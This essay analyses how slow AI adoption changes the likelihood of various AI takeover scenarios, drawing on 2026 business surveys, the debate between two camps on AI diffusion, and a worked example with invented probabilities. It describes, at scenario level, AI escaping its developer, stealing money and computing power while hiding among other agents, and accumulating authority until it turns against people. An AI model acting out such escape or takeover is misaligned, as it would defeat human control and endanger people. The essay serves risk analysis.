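In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios, including several by Christiano and Critch and the older story of a single AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. For each scenario, they asked which decisions people would have to get wrong, how strong the pressure to deploy AI would have to be, how capable the AI would have to be, and how well short-term fixes would work.

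Slow takeover scenarios generally require less capable AI than fast ones, but more pressure on people to keep deploying dangerous systems. In the fast scenarios, the takeover is over before anyone can respond, so it doesn't matter whether people would have kept using a dangerous system. But the AI usually begins with almost nothing, so it has to be extraordinarily capable to win. In most of the slow scenarios, AI already runs factories and manages money when it turns against people, so it can win with far less ability. These scenarios are convincing only if there is an explanation for why companies and governments kept deploying such systems for years, even after some had failed.

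Slow adoption makes the slow scenarios less likely, more so than the fast ones. It suggests that the pressure to deploy AI isn't very strong, and it leaves AI in a worse starting position. The fast scenarios don't need years of such pressure, and most of them already assume a poor starting position.

It is unclear how much an AI's poor starting position would protect people. In Clarke and Martin's economic comparison, an AI that everyone opposed would need a large share of the world's money, computing power or weapons. Their historical comparison suggests it might need much less, since Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe about 20 years later. But Hitler, like Stalin, had millions of people working for him, and an AI that few people used would first have to find helpers.

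Commercial adoption also reflects only part of the pressure. Clarke and Martin also mention military advantage, and shareholders who profit from misaligned systems and lobby against regulation.

The most dangerous case may be one where fixes for misalignment work on weak systems but fail on strong ones, because each early success encourages people to hand over more to AI. If fixes always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, early disasters would probably persuade people to stop. With slow adoption, people would have handed over less by the time the fixes stopped working.

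### What each scenario needs from adoption

In this table, slow diffusion means that AI becomes as capable as it otherwise would, but firms, governments and the public take much longer to adopt it.

| Scenario | Spread it needs | What the spread supplies | Effect of slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's economy of poor measures | Consequential roles in firms, police forces and regulators | Power, and dependence that people can't reverse | Much less likely while people can still do the work and the checking |
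| Production Web | Automated firms in every basic industry | Supplies that don't depend on people | Less likely, unless automated firms outgrow the others |
| Systems that fail together after a shock | AI running infrastructure or armed forces | A way for failures to spread | Less likely, and easier to recover from |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replacing people in most work | Institutions that no longer need people | Later, with more time to resist |
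| Training on users' approval | Some users, real or simulated | The misaligned aim | Fault about as likely, but it affects fewer people |
| Sable | None outside its developer | Nothing essential, though wider use offers more chips and robots | Escape about as likely, but replacing human industry takes longer |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | None | Nothing essential | Almost no change |
| *AI 2027* | Internal use, then senior officials, then factories | Faster research, then authority and robots | Little change, unless officials also hold back |
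| AI that earns money and authority | A few organisations with large budgets | The starting position | Less likely |
| AI that steals money and computing power | None, beyond a digital economy | Other AI agents to hide among | Could go either way |
| One careless developer among many | Many developers, even with few users | More chances of failure | Little change |

In some of these scenarios, the people who matter most are a few officials or fund managers, whose use of AI barely affects national adoption figures. A low figure is therefore more reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about an AI that wins the trust of a cabinet.

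### How many firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of them whether they have used it in any business function in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses answering yes rising from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey covering late September and early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six recent surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with one to four.

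Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that the plans firms reported at the start of 2025 matched their actual use by the end of June. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20 to 23 per cent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months, so the autumn adoption figure was slightly higher than firms had expected.

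Longer comparisons are less reliable because the bureau has changed its question. It used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The broader question then raised the figure to about 18 per cent. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", which it explains is the new name for AI. Nobody knows yet whether the new wording will change the answers.

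Other measures give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, a business-payments company whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. These figures don't necessarily contradict the bureau's, because a firm can pay for a subscription that nobody has used for two weeks.

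British figures are a little higher than the Census Bureau's. A government survey from early 2026 found that 32 per cent of businesses used AI, twice the previous year's share (Ingham 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). In June the Office for National Statistics found that 35 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used it. A larger share of workers, 55 per cent, said they used AI for work or education.

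### Wide use and real authority

Most of this use is shallow. Only 10 per cent of the adopters in the ONS survey, or 3.5 per cent of all businesses of that size, said they used AI extensively. The government survey that Ingham describes found that adopters mainly used AI to generate text, most often for administration, and that only 14 per cent of businesses considered it highly or critically important. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of adopters in the United States used AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half a week using AI, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

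Firms also report little effect on jobs so far. In the winter of 2025–26 the Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent saw no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2 per cent a decrease. The ONS found that, among British businesses that used AI to improve their operations, 6 per cent had cut staff because of it and 1 per cent had added some. The roles affected were often clerical, creative or analytical, so office workers would probably be the first to notice a larger change.

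These surveys could miss jobs that were never created, because a firm that used AI instead of hiring someone might report no change. The executives also expect more change, with AI reducing employment by an average of 0.7 per cent over three years. Even that reduction would be far smaller than the wholesale replacement of people that gradual disempowerment requires.

Small amounts of AI use can have large effects. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI had plausibly determined the Trump administration's tariff rates for different countries. The AI Futures Project notes that the method made little mathematical sense but matched what four popular models recommended when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI but wouldn't say who had done the calculation. If the reports were right, one short conversation affected trade with much of the world while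 adding almost nothing to the hours of AI use measured in surveys.

Even if AI influenced the tariffs, it had no authority over them, because a human president approved them and could change them. Adoption figures don't show how often AI's decisions take effect without such approval, since a bank that lets AI approve loans and a bank whose staff use it to write emails both count as adopters. That frequency would be the most useful figure for judging how close we are to the economy Christiano describes.

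### The two camps on diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect important work to change slowly. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the technology behind today's chatbots. They consider safety a major reason for the slow adoption, because it is hard to anticipate what a complicated model will do in every situation.

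In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project replies that those tools were the most advanced AI of the 2010s and tell us little about general-purpose models, which people can use without a formal purchase or months of training. It also doubts that companies are so careful. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that some companies are careless and that users forgive them, but weaker evidence about courts and insurers, whose mistakes are harder to undo.

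The 2026 surveys partly support both sides. Most firms are adopting AI gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but individuals are ahead of their employers, as the AI Futures Project argued.

The two camps found more to agree on in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025. They expect AI to diffuse fairly gradually until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that if this happens within a decade, the effects won't be normal at all. They think AI's diffusion into the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it. But they say that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.

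If all those recommendations were followed, AI would be widely used but have little authority. People would see more of its failures without giving it a strong starting position, so this is probably a better aim than slow adoption in general.

The essay is already partly out of date. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but an OpenAI model has already refuted the geometry conjecture that Barak cites. Over the past year, the share of American businesses using AI rose by only about seven percentage points. Capability has grown faster than either camp predicted while adoption has stayed gradual, and this combination most favours scenarios triggered by capability.

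The most important remaining disagreement is over whether a company will develop strong AGI in a laboratory. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that none will, because AI will have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. Self-driving cars, for example, needed more than two decades of practice on progressively harder roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In its view, the cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and AI companies may be able to change that.

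If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption would also slow gains in capability, and even an escape like Sable's would come only after years of real-world use. If they are wrong, a company could build a system capable of such an escape while most firms still used chatbots to draft letters. The surveys can't settle this because they measure how people use AI, not what is needed to improve it.

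### Customers pay for computing power

AI companies need money from customers to expand their computing power, even if their models don't need to learn from those customers. If weak demand limited a company to doubling its computing power each year, instead of roughly quadrupling it as OpenAI has, reaching 64 times its present level would take six years instead of three.

Better algorithms would shorten this delay. If they made each chip four times as useful every year, the company's effective computing power would grow 16-fold a year with strong demand and eightfold with weak demand. It would reach 4,096 times the present level in three years with strong demand and in four with weak demand, a delay of one year. The delay might be longer in practice, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

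Revenue depends on how much customers pay as well as how many there are. A few thousand engineering firms could bring in more revenue than millions of people who use a free chatbot. Current adopters seem willing to spend more. Ingham reports that 65 per cent of the British businesses that use or plan to use AI expect larger AI budgets. Investors and governments might also fund AI for years in the hope of a large return or a military advantage.

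In the short term, weak demand could speed up research by freeing chips. A company that used 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers would have 40 per cent left for research. If demand halved, it could use 70 per cent for research, at least until the lost revenue stopped it from buying more chips. The loss of revenue is a good reason to expect some delay, but the delay could be small or come too late.

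### Firms run by AI could bypass slow adopters

Established firms that adopt AI slowly can delay an automated economy only if they keep their customers. A new firm that used AI for almost everything wouldn't have to retrain staff or persuade managers to give up their jobs. If its products were cheaper or better, it could grow while older firms were still considering whether to try AI.

There are weak signs of such a pattern. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among younger and more productive firms. In the ONS survey, 17 per cent of adopters with fewer than ten employees used AI extensively, compared with 9 per cent of those with 250 or more, though large firms were often unsure how much they used it. Extensive use at a small firm may only mean that every employee uses a chatbot, so these figures don't show that AI is running any firms.

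Suppose AI-run firms have 1 per cent of an industry's sales and double their share every year. After three years they would have 8 per cent, and a prediction of slow diffusion would still look sensible. After six years they would have 64 per cent, even if no older firm had changed how it worked.

Growth that fast is unlikely in industries where a new firm needs a banking licence, a mine or a hospital. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, but slow adoption might have delayed superintelligence. Competition also can't replace a police force or a ministry, because neither has a rival that could take over its work. The bypass argument therefore supports the Production Web much more than it supports the parts of Christiano's story where public institutions give up control.

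### AI companies can adopt faster than their customers

AI companies are unusually skilled at using AI, and few rules limit what they do with it internally. The research that OpenAI's agents already do would hardly affect the Census Bureau's survey results, because each survey goes to 200,000 businesses and only a handful of companies develop the strongest models. That research also has little to do with whether estate agents use AI. According to Ingham, 45 per cent of British real estate businesses now do.

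Both camps in the Asterisk essay agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, although they disagree about how far automated research could go. They want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control.

Slow adoption elsewhere would make that information more valuable, because people who saw only the modest tools in their offices might underestimate what AI can do.

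### A worked example with invented probabilities

The numbers in this example are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose that under fast diffusion, an adoption-dependent catastrophe and a capability-triggered one each have a 4 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they can't both happen, so the total is 8 per cent.

Now suppose slow diffusion reduces the adoption-dependent risk to 1.5 per cent but raises the capability-triggered risk by a fifth, to 4.8 per cent, because people see fewer warning signs. The total falls to 6.3 per cent, but the capability-triggered share rises from half to about three quarters. People would be safer overall, but further delays in adoption would do little to reduce most of the remaining risk.

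Other assumptions give quite different totals. Every row in this table starts from a total of 8 per cent under fast diffusion.

| Assumptions about slow diffusion | Adoption-dependent risk | Capability-triggered risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1.5% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Lost revenue also cuts the capability-triggered risk by a quarter | 1.5% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| AI-run firms bypass many slow adopters | 3% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
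| Fewer warnings raise the capability-triggered risk by three quarters | 1.5% | 7% | 8.5% |
| The risks under fast diffusion are 1% adoption-dependent and 7% capability-triggered | 0.4% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Slow adoption raises total risk when it adds more capability-triggered risk than the adoption-dependent risk it removes. In the original example, it removes 2.5 percentage points and adds 0.8, so the added risk would have to be more than three times as large for the total to rise.

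The result depends just as much on how the original 8 points were split. With the same proportional changes, slow adoption raises the total risk if the adoption-dependent scenarios accounted for less than about 1.9 of those points. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from systems like Sable should therefore worry that slow adoption will do more harm than good, while someone who finds Christiano's economy about as likely should welcome it.

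The increase of a fifth is a guess. Slow adoption would also leave an escaped AI with fewer robots and fewer people used to taking its instructions. If that made the AI a sixth less likely to succeed, the capability-triggered risk would return to 4 per cent and the total would fall to 5.5 per cent.

The choice of 20 years also matters, because slow diffusion may only postpone some of the adoption-dependent risk. If half of the 2.5 points returned after the 20 years, the eventual total would be about 7.6 per cent instead of 6.3, and roughly three quarters of the apparent benefit would be risk delayed rather than avoided.
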